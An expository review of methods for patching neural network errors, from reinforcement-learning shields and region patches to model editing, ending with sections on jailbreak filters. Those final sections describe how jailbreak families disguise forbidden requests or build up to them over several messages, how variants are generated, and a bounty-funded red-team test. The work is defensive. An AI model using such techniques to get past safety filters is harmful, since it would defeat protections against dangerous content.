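Engineers can avoid the problem when the surroundings are a computer program. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that generates the model directly from a simulated grid world and computes the shield once, before training starts. This method can't produce an exact model of a city street. In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to reach a goal by crossing slippery ground without ending up in lava. Because the outcome of each step is uncertain, the shield uses the probability of ever reaching the lava and a threshold set by the user.

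### When the rule relies on the network's perception

For their proof, Alshiekh and colleagues also assume that the shield receives a correct description of the current state, a condition that matters more for neural networks. Suppose the gauge reads 90 litres when the tank really holds 95. The shield correctly calculates from the reading that the level can rise to at most 90 + 6 = 96, so it allows the valve to open, and the real level can reach 101.

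In many products, the rule relies on the neural network's own description of the situation. For example, a self-driving car may use a network to find pedestrians in camera images and a rule to brake if there is a pedestrian ahead. Because the rule checks the network's description, we can prove only that the car's action is safe if that description is right. If the network misses a pedestrian, the same error causes the car's planner to drive on and prevents the rule from firing.

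How much this limitation matters depends on why the failures happen. Suppose that in 30 of 100 dangerous moments, the network detected the pedestrian but the car chose a bad action anyway, and in the other 70 it missed the pedestrian. The braking rule can correct at most 30, however good its logic is. If the rule also fires when a separate radar reports an obstacle, and the radar detects 80% of the pedestrians the network missed, the rule can correct up to 30 + 56 = 86. The 80% has to be measured on the missed pedestrians, not on pedestrians in general, because whatever made someone hard for the camera to pick out, such as a parked van in the way, may also make them hard for the radar to detect.

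A rule can also read the raw sensor data directly. The rules in Ashrov and Katz's framework receive the same readings as the network, so a rule for the robot can check the lidar distance straight ahead without relying on the network's interpretation. Such a rule would still work if the network misinterpreted the readings in any way, but not if the readings themselves were wrong, for example because the laser passed through a glass door. It also only works for conditions that simple code can test on raw readings, such as distance. Simple code can't recognise a school bus with its stop sign out, the kind of condition Waymo has needed for its cars, so a rule about school buses depends on something else in the car recognising the bus.

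### Patching one linear region

When simple code can't recognise the failure, a patch can use the network's own arithmetic as its trigger. Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, does this for ReLU networks, a common type in which each node computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it's positive, or zero otherwise. As long as the same nodes stay positive, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The possible inputs therefore divide into many regions with straight edges, each with its own linear formula. The straight segments in Sotoudeh and Thakur's toy network, described earlier, are regions of this kind.

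REASSURE finds the region that contains the known failure and calculates the smallest linear correction that makes every output in that region acceptable. It then adds a small network whose output equals the correction inside the region and fades to zero just outside it. The original weights don't change. In effect, this is an override rule with the input condition "x is in this region", except that it adds to the original network's output instead of replacing it.

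The toy network makes a good example. Its output is −x for inputs from 0 to 1, and −1 for inputs from 1 to 2. Suppose someone notices the output −1 at input 1.5, where it should be between −0.2 and 0, and suppose the same requirement applies to the whole region from 1 to 2. The smallest correction that works is to add 0.8. REASSURE multiplies this by a switch, g, which is 1 inside the region and falls to 0 over a short distance outside it. The engineer chooses how short. With a distance of 0.1:

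```
g(x) = 1                 for x from 1 to 2
g(x) = 1 − 10·(1 − x)    for x from 0.9 to 1
g(x) = 0                 for x from 0 to 0.9

patched output = original output + 0.8 · g(x)
```

| Input | Original output | Patched output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 0.95 | −0.95 | −0.55 |
| 1.0 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.5 (known failure) | −1 | −0.2 |
| 1.8 | −1 | −0.2 |

The patch corrects every input from 1 to 2, although the engineer saw only one of them. But if the output at 0.95 should also have been between −0.2 and 0, the patch doesn't correct it, because 0.95 is just outside the patched region. The network's arithmetic determines the regions, and there's no reason for them to match the sets of inputs that a person would call the same failure.

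Fu and Li prove that the method always finds a patch, that the patch corrects the whole region, and that it leaves every region that doesn't touch the patched one unchanged. If the switch falls off steeply enough, no neighbouring region goes from correct to incorrect. New patches also can't undo old ones, a guarantee that hand-written rules in general don't have. Where two patched regions touch, the method combines the patches so that the corrections aren't added twice.

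All of this assumes that one requirement is right for the whole region. For an image classifier, the requirement is that every image in the region gets the label that was correct for the known failure. If an image in the region should have a different label, the patched network will misclassify it.

A patched region contains infinitely many inputs but may include almost none that occur in practice. Fu and Li tested REASSURE on a network that read 98.0% of handwritten test digits correctly before patching. The standard test set has 10,000 images, so the network misread about 200. After they patched 100 of those, accuracy rose to 99.0%, the gain expected from those 100 images alone. Smaller trials showed the same pattern, with accuracy of 98.1% after 10 patches, 98.2% after 20 and 98.5% after 50. The 100 patches therefore corrected roughly none of the other 100 misread digits, although rounding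 could hide about ten corrections. This test is harsh because many of the other digits were probably not near variants of the patched ones in any sense. Still, if the regions were large enough to hold several real images each, the patches should have corrected some of the remaining errors.

REASSURE did much better on a small aircraft network with only three inputs, where Fu and Li could list every region that mattered. The requirement was that the network advise "strong right" when another aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 regions where the network broke this requirement and patched them all, which gives complete coverage of that failure. None of the 79 correct regions they checked in the mirror-image situation became incorrect, and overall accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%. Each patch adds about 66 numbers to the network, so 87 patches add about 5,700, nearly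 twice the 3,000 or so in the original. The DeepRM proof and this one both work because someone could list every case of the failure, which nobody can do for photographs.

For large image networks, Fu and Li attach the patch at a later layer, where the network has already turned the image into a shorter list of features. A patch there might also apply to other images with similar features, but it loses the guarantee about distant inputs, because two very different images may have similar features at that layer. They tested this on a ten-label version of AlexNet, an older image classifier. Patching 50 misclassified images lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 83.1% to 81.3%.

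### Provable changes to the weights

Sotoudeh and Thakur's method changes the network's own weights instead of adding a rule layer, but it comes with a similar proof, and they tested it on held-out failures. As we saw earlier, changing one weight in their toy network changes both the slope of a segment and where the segment begins. They separate the two effects by using two copies of the network. The first copy never changes and only determines which nodes are active. The second copy computes the output with those nodes active, and the repair changes only this copy's weights.

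If the weight in the toy example now goes from 1 to 2, the output becomes x − 1 for x between 1 and 2. The segment still begins at x = 1, but the output jumps there from −1 to 0. In a deeper network, changing one weight can still alter the slope in every region.

With the regions fixed, the output at any input changes in proportion to the changes in one layer's weights. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the smallest change to that layer that corrects all the known failures, or prove that no such change exists. It can also repair every point on a line or a flat surface by checking only the corners of the regions there. The output is linear within each region, so if it meets the requirement at every corner, it also meets it in between.

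Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an aircraft network on ten flat slices through its five-dimensional input space, then tested it on 5,466 failures of the same safety property from outside the repair set. They also repaired their digit reader on 100 of the clear-to-foggy lines described earlier and tested it on 10,000 other foggy images. They compared the results with fine-tuning, which continues training the network on a small set of examples collected after the failures were found. For the foggy images, the table shows the net gain, which is the number of errors corrected minus the number of new errors.

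| Test and method | Held-out failures corrected | Correct outputs lost |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft, provable repair | 5,176 of 5,466 (95%) | 0 of 5,466 |
| Aircraft, fine-tuning | 5,250 of 5,466 (96%) | 650 of 5,466 |
| Foggy digits, provable repair of layer 2 | 4,290 of 8,050 (53%) | 2.4 points of accuracy on clear digits |
| Foggy digits, provable repair of layer 3 | 4,600 of 8,050 (57%) | 5.9 points |
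| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, better settings | 6,000 of 8,050 (75%) | 3.2 points |
| Foggy digits, fine-tuning, worse settings | 3,770 of 8,050 (47%) | 31.4 points |

The aircraft result is very good, with 95% coverage and no side effects in the sample. But the proof applies only to the ten slices, so it did not guarantee the measured 95%. Fine-tuning has no proof, and bad settings can wreck the network, but with good settings it covered more of the foggy digits than provable repair did. A more cautious form of fine-tuning, which changes one layer and stops early, corrected all 5,466 held-out aircraft failures when applied to either of the last two layers, with side effects below 1%. However, it got between 10 and 50 of the sampled repair points wrong, compared with only 3 for the original network, so a method can do well on near variants and still be unreliable on the cases it was given.

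Coverage also falls as the variants move away from the repaired cases. In an earlier paper, *Correcting Deep Neural Networks with Small, Generalizing Patches*, Sotoudeh and Thakur studied an aircraft network with several faults, including a stripe of positions behind the plane where it advised turning towards an attacker. They patched such faults on one slice of the inputs at a time, changing as few as 5 of the network's 13,000 weights, and then checked the patches on a second slice in which both aircraft flew 50 kilometres per hour faster. A patch for one set of unwanted "pockets" of strong turns removed about 98% of the violations on the slice it targeted and about 57% on the faster one. Another patch, meant to make the advice symmetrical, removed 74% and 60%.

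Fu and Li tested both approaches on handwritten digits. When they used provable weight repair to fix 100 images, the same number as with REASSURE, test accuracy fell from 98.0% to 96.1%. The repair corrected those 100 images, so it must have caused errors on at least about 290 others that the network used to get right. REASSURE's patches caused hardly any new errors, but they also had almost no effect on images other than the ones they fixed. Weight changes affect many more inputs, so they could correct thousands of unseen foggy digits but can also damage correct outputs far from the failure.

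A repair seems to fix more failures when they share a cause. In *NNrepair*, Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021) look for the weights that contribute most to wrong answers and solve for small changes to them. Accuracy rose by up to 45.56 percentage points on images for which an attacker had tampered with the training data, 10.40 points on adversarial images, and only 0.20 points on ordinary ones. This is probably because the tampering gave the first group of failures a single cause that changing a few weights could undo, while the ordinary errors had little in common.

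SqueezeNet makes an ordinary error when it labels the squirrel "sea lion". The picture comes from a collection of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, and Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired SqueezeNet on 752 of them. The repaired network classified all 752 correctly, but its accuracy on normal photographs fell by 5.3 points. Sotoudeh and Thakur could not measure how well the repair generalized to similar images, because the photographs had no common feature from which to build a test set.

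## Experiments with rules and other patches on known model errors

Near variants of a misread input are easier to produce for sentences than for photographs, so text models allow a more direct test. Researchers read some of a model's errors, write a fix, and count how many other errors it corrects. Murty, Manning and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (2022). They tried the same fixes as ordinary code, as instructions to the model, and as conditions that a trained model used to decide whether a fix applied to an input.

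### One patch in three forms

Murty and colleagues trained T5-large, a language model with 770 million parameters, to judge whether a review is positive or negative and whether a text shows that two people are married. For most of the tests on real text, they read 10 to 20 of the model's errors and wrote a handful of patches of the form "if (condition), then (consequence)". One patch for restaurant slang is "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

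The version in code uses regular expressions, the text patterns mentioned earlier. For example, a rule with the pattern `[12] stars?` fires on any review that contains "1 star", "2 star", "1 stars" or "2 stars". A pattern can list many alternatives, but it only compares characters and ignores what a sentence means.

For the version with instructions, they put the patch's text in front of the review and let the model read both. The version with a gate adds two trained parts to the model. One part, g, estimates the probability that the condition c is true of the input x. The other, I, gives a new answer based on the input and the consequence q. If f is the original model, then:

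```
patched output = g(x, c) · I(x, q) + (1 − g(x, c)) · f(x)
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 20% chance of being positive. The gate gives a 90% probability (g) that the slang patch applies, and the patch's new answer gives a 95% chance of being positive. The patched output is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, so the review now counts as positive. For "The police found a bomb in the restaurant", g might be only 5%, and the output would stay close to the original. If g could only be 0 or 1 and the consequence were just a label, the patch would be an override rule with an input condition. When the system holds several patches, it uses the one with the highest g.

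Murty and colleagues trained both parts on made-up sentences. Many contain a nonsense word, as in "The food at the restaurant was wug", and the patch defines "wug" as good or bad. The word's meaning changes from example to example, so the model has to use the patch to get the answer right. The trained gate accepts new patches without further training.

### What the patches corrected and what they broke

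The table gives accuracy in percent, except in two rows. The second row gives the share of outputs that stayed the same when a patch did not apply. The last row gives F1, a score out of 100 that combines the share of reported couples that are real with the share of real couples that the model found.

| Test | Original model | Rules in code | Patch as instruction | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
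| Abstract conditions, patch applies | 50.0 | 50.0 | 68.7 | 100 |
| Abstract conditions, patch does not apply | – | 100 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Reviews with slang | 89.1 | 91.9 | 85.2 | 93.2 |
| Slang words in their usual sense | 100 | 88.1 | 70.1 | 100 |
| Reviews that mention stars | 93.1 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 94.5 |
| Clothing reviews | 89.6 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.1 |
| Finding spouses (F1) | 65.5 | 61.0 | 65.7 | 72.9 |

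In the tests with abstract conditions, a typical patch makes a review negative if it describes food as weird. The patch should apply to "The pizza at the restaurant was weird" but not to "The waiter was weird" or "The tacos were not weird". The coded rules changed nothing, so they had no side effects but missed every sentence where the patch should apply, while the gate handled both kinds of sentence correctly.

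The gate performed worse on real reviews. Murty and colleagues labelled the opinions on food and on service in a sample of Yelp reviews, then used patches such as "if food is good, then label is positive". Where the two opinions differed, the original model gave the patch's label 52.1% of the time, the coded rules 55.1% and the gate 79.6%. Where the patch did not apply, the gate left 99.4% of outputs unchanged.

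The coded rules did better on slang. The original model got about 194 of the 1,784 slang reviews wrong, and the rules reduced that number by about 50. Coverage was therefore at least a quarter, and possibly higher, because any new errors that the rules caused would hide some corrections. But the test may include the errors that Murty and colleagues had read. If there were 20 of them and the rules corrected them all, coverage of the remaining errors could be as low as 17%. The gate reduced the errors by about 73.

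The control set has 67 sentences that use the same words in their usual sense, and the rules caused errors on eight of them. The published code shows how this can happen. It replaces "bomb" with "good" in any text that also contains "food", "service" or "restaurant". The control sentence "The bomb was found by the police at the restaurant" therefore becomes "The good was found by the police at the restaurant".

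For reviews that mention stars, two patches label a review negative if it gives zero, one or two stars. The coded version wrongly applies to a positive review that says "Will deduct 1 star for the service but otherwise everything was excellent", because it contains the phrase "1 star". Over 3,172 reviews, the rules led to about 13 more errors than the original model made.

On clothing reviews, the code scored 0.1 points below the gate, a difference of about three reviews out of 2,919. The patches look for "boxy" and for phrases like "needs to be returned". People who write that a dress needs to be returned nearly always dislike it, so ignoring the rest of the sentence makes the code only slightly less accurate.

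The coded rules may account for little of the fall in F1 from 65.5 to 61.0 on spouses. The extra training on made-up sentences lowered F1 to 61.4 before anyone applied a patch. In a test where the rules changed nothing, the score with the rules matches the retrained model's and not the original's, so Murty and colleagues probably applied the rules to the retrained model. If they did, the rules themselves lowered F1 by only 0.4 points.

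The gate also made mistakes that its score of 72.9 on the same task doesn't show. Used one at a time, the seven patches gave F1 scores between 49.4 and 66.8, because the gate often applied the only available patch to texts where its condition was false. With all seven available, the gate usually chose a better patch. Even then, a manual check found that the chosen patch applied in only 42.9% of the cases where the output changed. It applied in 72.3% of the changes that produced a correct answer, so more than a quarter of those corrections came from a patch that should not have been used. An operator who adds patches one by one, as failures come in, might make the product worse at first.

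### Was the comparison fair to the rules?

Murty and colleagues chose the abstract conditions because regular expressions would struggle with them, so the score of 50.0 was expected. They also wrote the competing regular expressions themselves, and most of these only check whether a fixed phrase appears in the text. For one of the abstract tests, the rule looks for "food is" followed directly by the adjective, so it would miss "the food was" with the same adjective. In an afternoon, an engineer could list fifty dishes and several forms of the verb, and could make the star rule ignore "deduct". Those rules would have covered more, but each addition handles only the wordings the engineer thought of.

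The control set shows that the slang rules can misfire, but not how often they would in use. Yelp restaurant reviews rarely mention real bombs. If 1 in 1,000 reviews with the word "bomb" meant it literally, the rules would rarely misfire on reviews with that word, whatever the score on 67 sentences written to expose such errors. The star review is better evidence of harm because it is an ordinary thing for a customer to write.

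The model, T5, is also old and small. When the patch was placed in front of the input, T5 often copied the patch's label whether or not the condition held. Murty and colleagues saw the same problem with GPT-3, then among the largest models available, but they thought bigger models might learn to follow patches without special training. The scores for patches as instructions are therefore a poor guide to current models. The coded rules are not outdated in this way, because searching for a phrase works the same as it did in 2022.

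### Training on the errors instead

Murty and colleagues also compared the gate with fine-tuning. They trained the original model on 2 to 128 labelled examples from each group to see how many it needed to match the accuracy of the patches. The star reviews and the spouses each took more than 100. The slang reviews took only 16, but accuracy on the control set fell considerably as they added examples and varied a lot between runs. The training examples mostly used "bomb" as praise, so the model could learn that the word is always positive. Fine-tuning therefore led to much the same mistake as the coded rule, but nobody can look up the faulty condition in a fine-tuned model and edit it.

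At Facebook, Sethi, Savenkov and colleagues (2021) tried training on known errors at a larger scale. *AutoNLU* describes their system for correcting a voice assistant that turns requests into commands. If the assistant misunderstands "Play my holiday cooking playlist", the system can generate a rule that applies when the same request arrives again. It does this only as a last resort, when nobody can find the cause of the error. Sethi and colleagues write that the drawback of such rules is "limited generalization" compared with new training data, but they do not measure it. They also note that existing rules sometimes contradict the correct interpretation of a request and need to be fixed.

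They tested retraining instead, using 1,207 failed requests. Adding five copies of each failed request to the training data raised accuracy on those requests from 5.5% to 95.8%. On a random sample of 32,854 requests from real use, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 95.4%, which removes about a quarter of the errors. But people often repeat the same requests to a voice assistant. One list of failures contains "play baby shark" 57 times, so some of the gain probably comes from exact repeats, which a rule would also have caught.

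Sethi and colleagues turned failed requests into templates, such as "Play my ___ playlist", and filled in other names, expecting the variety to help. The templates corrected fewer of the original failures than exact copies did (70.6%) and gave a slightly smaller gain in real use (95.0%). The researchers attribute this to badly made templates, some of which produced nonsense. Accuracy on a separate set of requests written by paid workers fell from 90.9% to 90.4% with exact copies and 90.0% with templates, in part because similar requests were labelled differently in the two sets of data.

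### SERAC

Researchers in "model editing" try to change a language model's answers to particular questions without changing its other answers. Some of their methods keep the original model, learn an edit's scope (the inputs to which it should apply), and override the model only within that scope. These methods closely resemble a rule layer, and researchers have tested them on reworded questions far more often than they have tested hand-written rules.

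*Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2022) introduces SERAC, which is a wrapper in the full sense because it needs no access to the model's weights. An operator stores corrections such as "Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson". For each new question, a small classifier estimates the probability that the question falls within the scope of each stored correction. If the highest probability is at least 0.5, a second small model answers using the question and that correction. Otherwise the original model answers. Both small models learn from a large collection of example edits, each paired with questions it should affect and questions it should not.

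The main comparison was with a lookup table, which stores an answer alongside the original model's internal representation of the question and returns that answer when a new question's representation is close enough. Mitchell and colleagues first tested simple rewordings. They then added harder related questions, such as "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM", and harder unrelated questions that look similar to the edited one. Each test applied ten edits at once. "Other answers changed" is the share of unrelated questions on which the answer differed from the original model's, regardless of whether it was correct.

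| Method | Rewordings answered correctly | Other answers changed | With harder questions: answered correctly | With harder questions: other answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERAC | 98.6% | 0.9% | 91.3% | 2.8% |
| Lookup table | 94.4% | 5.1% | 51.5% | 13.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 57.2% | 5.4% | 32.1% | 10.9% |

A better trigger alone would not have prevented the lookup table from losing nearly half its coverage, because the table can only return "Boris Johnson" and the right answer to the question about Theresa May is "false". Any override rule with a single fixed output has this problem when near variants need different answers. SERAC avoids it by generating a new answer each time.

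SERAC's remaining errors came mostly from the classifier that decides whether an edit applies. On the harder questions that an edit should affect, the classifier was right 85.5% of the time, compared with 98.7% for the model that writes the answer. In a fact-checking test, the classifier wrongly fired on 29.4% of claims that resembled an edit but fell outside its scope. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of two sentences that report 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths. A classifier that summarises each sentence separately can easily miss the difference, and one that reads both together did better.

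These results may overstate how well SERAC works in practice, because its classifier learned from the same kinds of edits as those in the test, and an operator may face kinds of failures that nobody collected examples for. SERAC may also do worse as edits accumulate. Suppose each stored edit has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly applied to an unrelated question, independently of the others. With 10 edits, about 1% of unrelated questions would trigger at least one, but with 2,000 edits, about 86% would. Mitchell and colleagues found little loss with 75 edits, the most they tried. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026) calls SERAC unsuitable for long sequences of edits and attributes this to catastrophic forgetting, where new training erases what a model learned before. But SERAC adds edits to a list without retraining, so a buildup of wrongly applied edits seems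 a more likely problem.

### GRACE and the size of the trigger

In *Aging with GRACE*, Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) use distance to decide which inputs a fix applies to. When the model makes an error, GRACE stores the list of numbers that one of the model's layers produced for that input, a replacement that leads to the right answer, and a radius. If a later input produces numbers within that radius of the stored ones, GRACE substitutes the replacement at that layer. Otherwise, the model runs as before.

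The radius changes as more errors arrive. If a new error is close to a stored one and has the same correct answer, GRACE enlarges the radius to include it. If the correct answer is different, GRACE shrinks the radius so that the old and new entries don't overlap. After 1,000 edits to a small question-answering model, GRACE had 137 entries, about one for every seven edits. The model scored 0.96 out of 1 on the edited questions and 0.69 on its original test, down from 0.72.

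The starting radius sets how broadly a fix triggers. Hartvigsen and colleagues tested several values on rewordings not used in the edits. A larger radius covered more of these rewordings but interfered more with other inputs. The choice of layer also mattered, because only some layers produce similar numbers for sentences with the same meaning.

In later tests on larger models, GRACE's corrections carried over to few rewordings. Fang, Xie and Ran (2026), in *HoReN*, tested it on four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. It answered only 1% to 6% of reworded questions correctly, but left unrelated answers unchanged. *MEMOIR* (2025) reports between 2% and 46% in different settings. *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* also reports that, after 2,000 edits, GRACE preserved unrelated answers better than the other methods tested but generalised poorly to rewordings.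 According to *PRISM Edit* (2026), methods like GRACE lag on rewordings because they depend on how well a new input matches a stored entry. An instance rule has the same limitation, although GRACE compares internal representations instead of words.

### Tests under realistic conditions

Most of the scores above come from benchmarks that make editing look easier than it is. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) took questions from three widely used collections that models had answered wrongly, edited the models to correct each answer, and then asked the same questions again the way a user would. Across six methods, the edited models answered correctly 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier papers. This test was easier than one using near variants, because it repeated the corrected questions.

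Two practices in earlier tests explain most of the difference. Testers fed the model the correct words one at a time as it answered, so an early mistake could not affect the rest. They also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model began with the target, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd". The old scoring would have ignored the continuation and counted the answer as correct.

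GRACE's accuracy depends heavily on the exact input. When Yang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B only the edited question and cut the answer to length, GRACE was right 99.2% of the time. When they put a general instruction before the same question, it was right 0.3% of the time, because the instruction moved the input outside the stored radius in most cases. Letting the model stop by itself caused a separate problem, reducing GRACE's score on the question alone to 30.1%. Ordinary rules that replace the whole output avoid this second problem, but a rule that tests for an exact input could fail just as badly when someone adds a greeting.

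Yang and colleagues then applied 1,000 edits in a row. The table gives averages over three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

| Method | What it changes | Edited questions answered correctly | Unrelated answers preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | existing weights | 40% | 9% |
| ROME | existing weights | 0.1% | 1% |
| WISE | an added memory, with a gate | 11% | 10% |
| GRACE | added entries, with a radius | 2% | 100% |

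Fine-tuning kept the most corrections but ruined nearly everything else, while GRACE kept the fewest and left nearly everything else intact. None of the methods both kept the corrections and preserved the rest, as a fix should. Yang and colleagues did not test SERAC or methods that put the corrected facts into the model's prompt, though they think the prompt-based methods may do better on such questions.

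Papers on newer methods report much higher coverage. Fang and colleagues changed only how GRACE matches inputs to its stored entries. GRACE measures the distance between two lists of numbers, which depends partly on how large the numbers are. Fang and colleagues found that the size of the numbers varies with wording and length, while the proportions between them carry most of the meaning. In a test with 1,000 edits on one model, comparing only the proportions raised the score on reworded questions from 7% to 33%. A further step, which moves each new input slightly towards the stored entries it most resembles, raised the score to 93%. About 99% of unrelated answers stayed the same.

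The unrelated questions in that test had little in common with the edits. On another benchmark, where the questions that should be unaffected concern the same people and relationships as the edits, the new method preserved only 63% to 68% of the answers and covered 75% to 77% of rewordings. This second benchmark is closer to the conditions that matter for a rule layer, because an operator who corrects one fact about a company's opening hours will get many other questions about the same company.

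Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited a recent type of model that looks up stored numbers for short sequences of words in its input. They changed only those numbers. A rewording may contain different sequences, so the edit may not affect it, much as a rule that searches for a phrase would not catch it. The researchers therefore had the model generate several rewordings of each question before the edit, and changed the stored numbers for all of them. On one standard benchmark, 97.0% of edits worked on rewordings not used in the editing. A simpler method that trains the stored numbers directly got 59.1%, although it worked on 99.0% of the original questions. With both methods, the model answered 85.2% of questions about other facts correctly, down from 86.8% before editing.

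Both of these 2026 results come from the methods' inventors and rely on the benchmarks where Yang and colleagues found inflated scores. Still, generating rewordings would be easy to add to an ordinary rule layer. Before writing a trigger, an engineer could ask a language model for fifty rewordings of the failed request, write the rule using half of them, and measure its coverage on the other half.

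## Experiments with language-model filters built from a few known bad prompts

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested fixes built from generated variants of known failures. The failures were jailbreaks, prompts that try to make a chatbot answer a request it would normally refuse. Most of the fixes were filters that check each prompt before it reaches the chatbot and block it if it looks harmful. Such a filter is an override rule with an input condition, and its replacement output is always a refusal. Since a refusal suits every harmful prompt, coverage here depends only on whether the filter blocks the prompt.

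### Six families of prompt

Peng and colleagues used six known families of jailbreak, each with its own method of writing the prompt. Some disguise the wording of a forbidden request, for example, while others lead up to it over several messages. Each method can be applied to almost any request, so the researchers drew three separate sets of 100 forbidden requests from a standard collection. They used the first set for the known failures, the second for new prompts from the same families, and the third for prompts from an altered version of each family, in which the disguise was different.

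A new prompt from the same family resembles the known bad prompt in form but contains a different request. An altered prompt resembles it less closely, like an old jailbreak that someone reworked after the operator blocked it.

The chatbots in the experiment were OpenAI's GPT-4o and two much smaller open models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to sort prompts into safe and unsafe, screened the prompts sent to each chatbot. Another language model judged whether each jailbreak produced a harmful answer, and the success rate is the share that did. To measure side effects, Peng and colleagues counted refusals of harmless prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

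### Five ways to build the fix

All five fixes used generated variants. For each jailbreak family, Peng and colleagues gave a language model an observed jailbreak and had it summarise the strategy, then write a new prompt in the same style with a different forbidden request. They tried this 1,000 times per family. Some attempts went wrong. For example, one variant that should have asked for a weapon asked for an alarm to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency.

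To build the regular-expression filter, Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet received one jailbreak or variant at a time and wrote a pattern to catch it and similar prompts. A program then checked that the pattern matched the prompt it was written for and none of a fixed set of harmless ones. If the pattern failed, Claude received feedback on the failure and tried again, up to five times. The filter kept every pattern that passed and blocked a prompt if any of them matched. Claude had 5,000 to 6,000 examples and variants to write patterns for, so the finished filter could contain thousands of rules.

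For the second fix, a learned gate, the researchers trained Llama Guard 2 further on the same jailbreaks and variants, mixed with an equal number of harmless prompts. They then adjusted its threshold so that it refused no more of the training prompts than before.

The remaining three fixes were simpler to build:

- a small classifier that worked from a numerical summary of each prompt;
- the original Llama Guard 2, shown the five known jailbreaks or variants most similar to each new prompt;
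- a reminder about the chatbot's principles, added to the end of the user's prompt.

### Results on close and altered prompts

Given one example from each family, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the jailbreak success rate by 99.6% on new prompts from the same families and by 93.6% on altered versions. Of 250 jailbreaks in each group that worked before the fix, about one from the same families and 16 altered versions would still work.

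The regular expressions reduced success within the families more than 15-fold, stopping at least 93% of the prompts that used to work. They did far better than the coded rules Murty and colleagues wrote for ordinary classification errors. On altered versions, the regular expressions lost considerably more of their effect than the classifier did, though Peng and colleagues show the size of the loss only in a chart. The likely reason is that prompts in one family share whole phrases. A pattern containing such a phrase catches new prompts that use it, whatever the request, but misses prompts in which someone has reworded it.

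Most of the fixes worked better on both kinds of prompt when they were built from more examples. All five also made the chatbots refuse more harmless prompts, though Peng and colleagues consider the increase acceptable, and it was smallest for the fine-tuned classifier. This was a mild test, because the harmless prompts used to build the fixes and those used to test them all came from WildChat. Peng and colleagues suspect that the classifier did well partly because training had fitted it to WildChat. A company whose customers write differently could see more harmless prompts refused.

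The altered versions were also chosen in advance, and nobody studied the finished filter to find a prompt it would miss, as an attacker could. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that people who know how the fix works may be able to design jailbreaks around it.

### How much the generated variants helped

Peng and colleagues repeated the experiment with fewer variants, down to none, still using one observed jailbreak per family. Averaged over both kinds of test prompt, jailbreaks got past the fine-tuned classifier 12% of the time without variants and about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per family. Variants roughly halved the jailbreaks' success rate against the regular expressions.

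By a rough estimate, the classifier stopped about two-thirds of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have succeeded when it learned from the observed examples alone, and about 97% when it also learned from variants. This assumes that close and altered prompts succeeded at about the same rate at the start. If so, a final rate of 1.3% after reductions of 99.6% and 93.6% implies a starting rate of about 38%.

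The version without variants is closer to ordinary practice, where an engineer writes a rule from one report. Even that version favoured the regular expressions, because the researchers repeated each observed jailbreak to keep the amount of data constant, so Claude could write many different patterns for the same prompt. The experiment shows that rules tuned on many generated variants can catch similar prompts, but most hand-written rules are tested under less favourable conditions.

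Using a stronger model to write the variants helped less than writing more variants. Replacing the weakest model (8 billion parameters) with the strongest (405 billion) cut the attack success rate against the classifier by about 40%, but the improvement was not steady from one model to the next. The other fixes hardly benefited from a stronger model.

In Sethi and colleagues' experiment at Facebook, generated templates corrected fewer failures than plain copies, but the task was different. A voice assistant needs the right command for each request, so a nonsensical training example can teach it a wrong one. A filter only has to recognise a jailbreak, and even the variant about the emergency alarm kept the right disguise.

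### Filters trained on a written policy

An operator can start from a description of what the chatbot must not do, without waiting for a known failure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of this kind from Anthropic. Its "constitution" lists, in plain language, kinds of content to block, such as how to acquire restricted chemicals, and kinds to allow, such as high-school chemistry. A language model writes example requests and answers of each kind. The researchers then create more examples by translating, rewording and disguising these, and add new jailbreaks that a model writes from descriptions of known techniques.

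They train two classifiers on the results. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the chatbot's answer as it appears and stops it if it seems to be turning harmful. The second classifier is close to a property rule because it looks for harmful content in the answer, however the user asked for it.

In the first test, Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. They could change their prompts after every refusal, which makes this a harder test than a fixed list of altered prompts. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's. But the prototype filter also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is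 too much for real use.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more selective version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it on jailbreaks that used disguises absent from its training. The chatbot alone refused 14% of them, and with the classifiers it refused over 95%. The classifiers therefore stopped at least 94% of the jailbreaks that the chatbot alone had not refused. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

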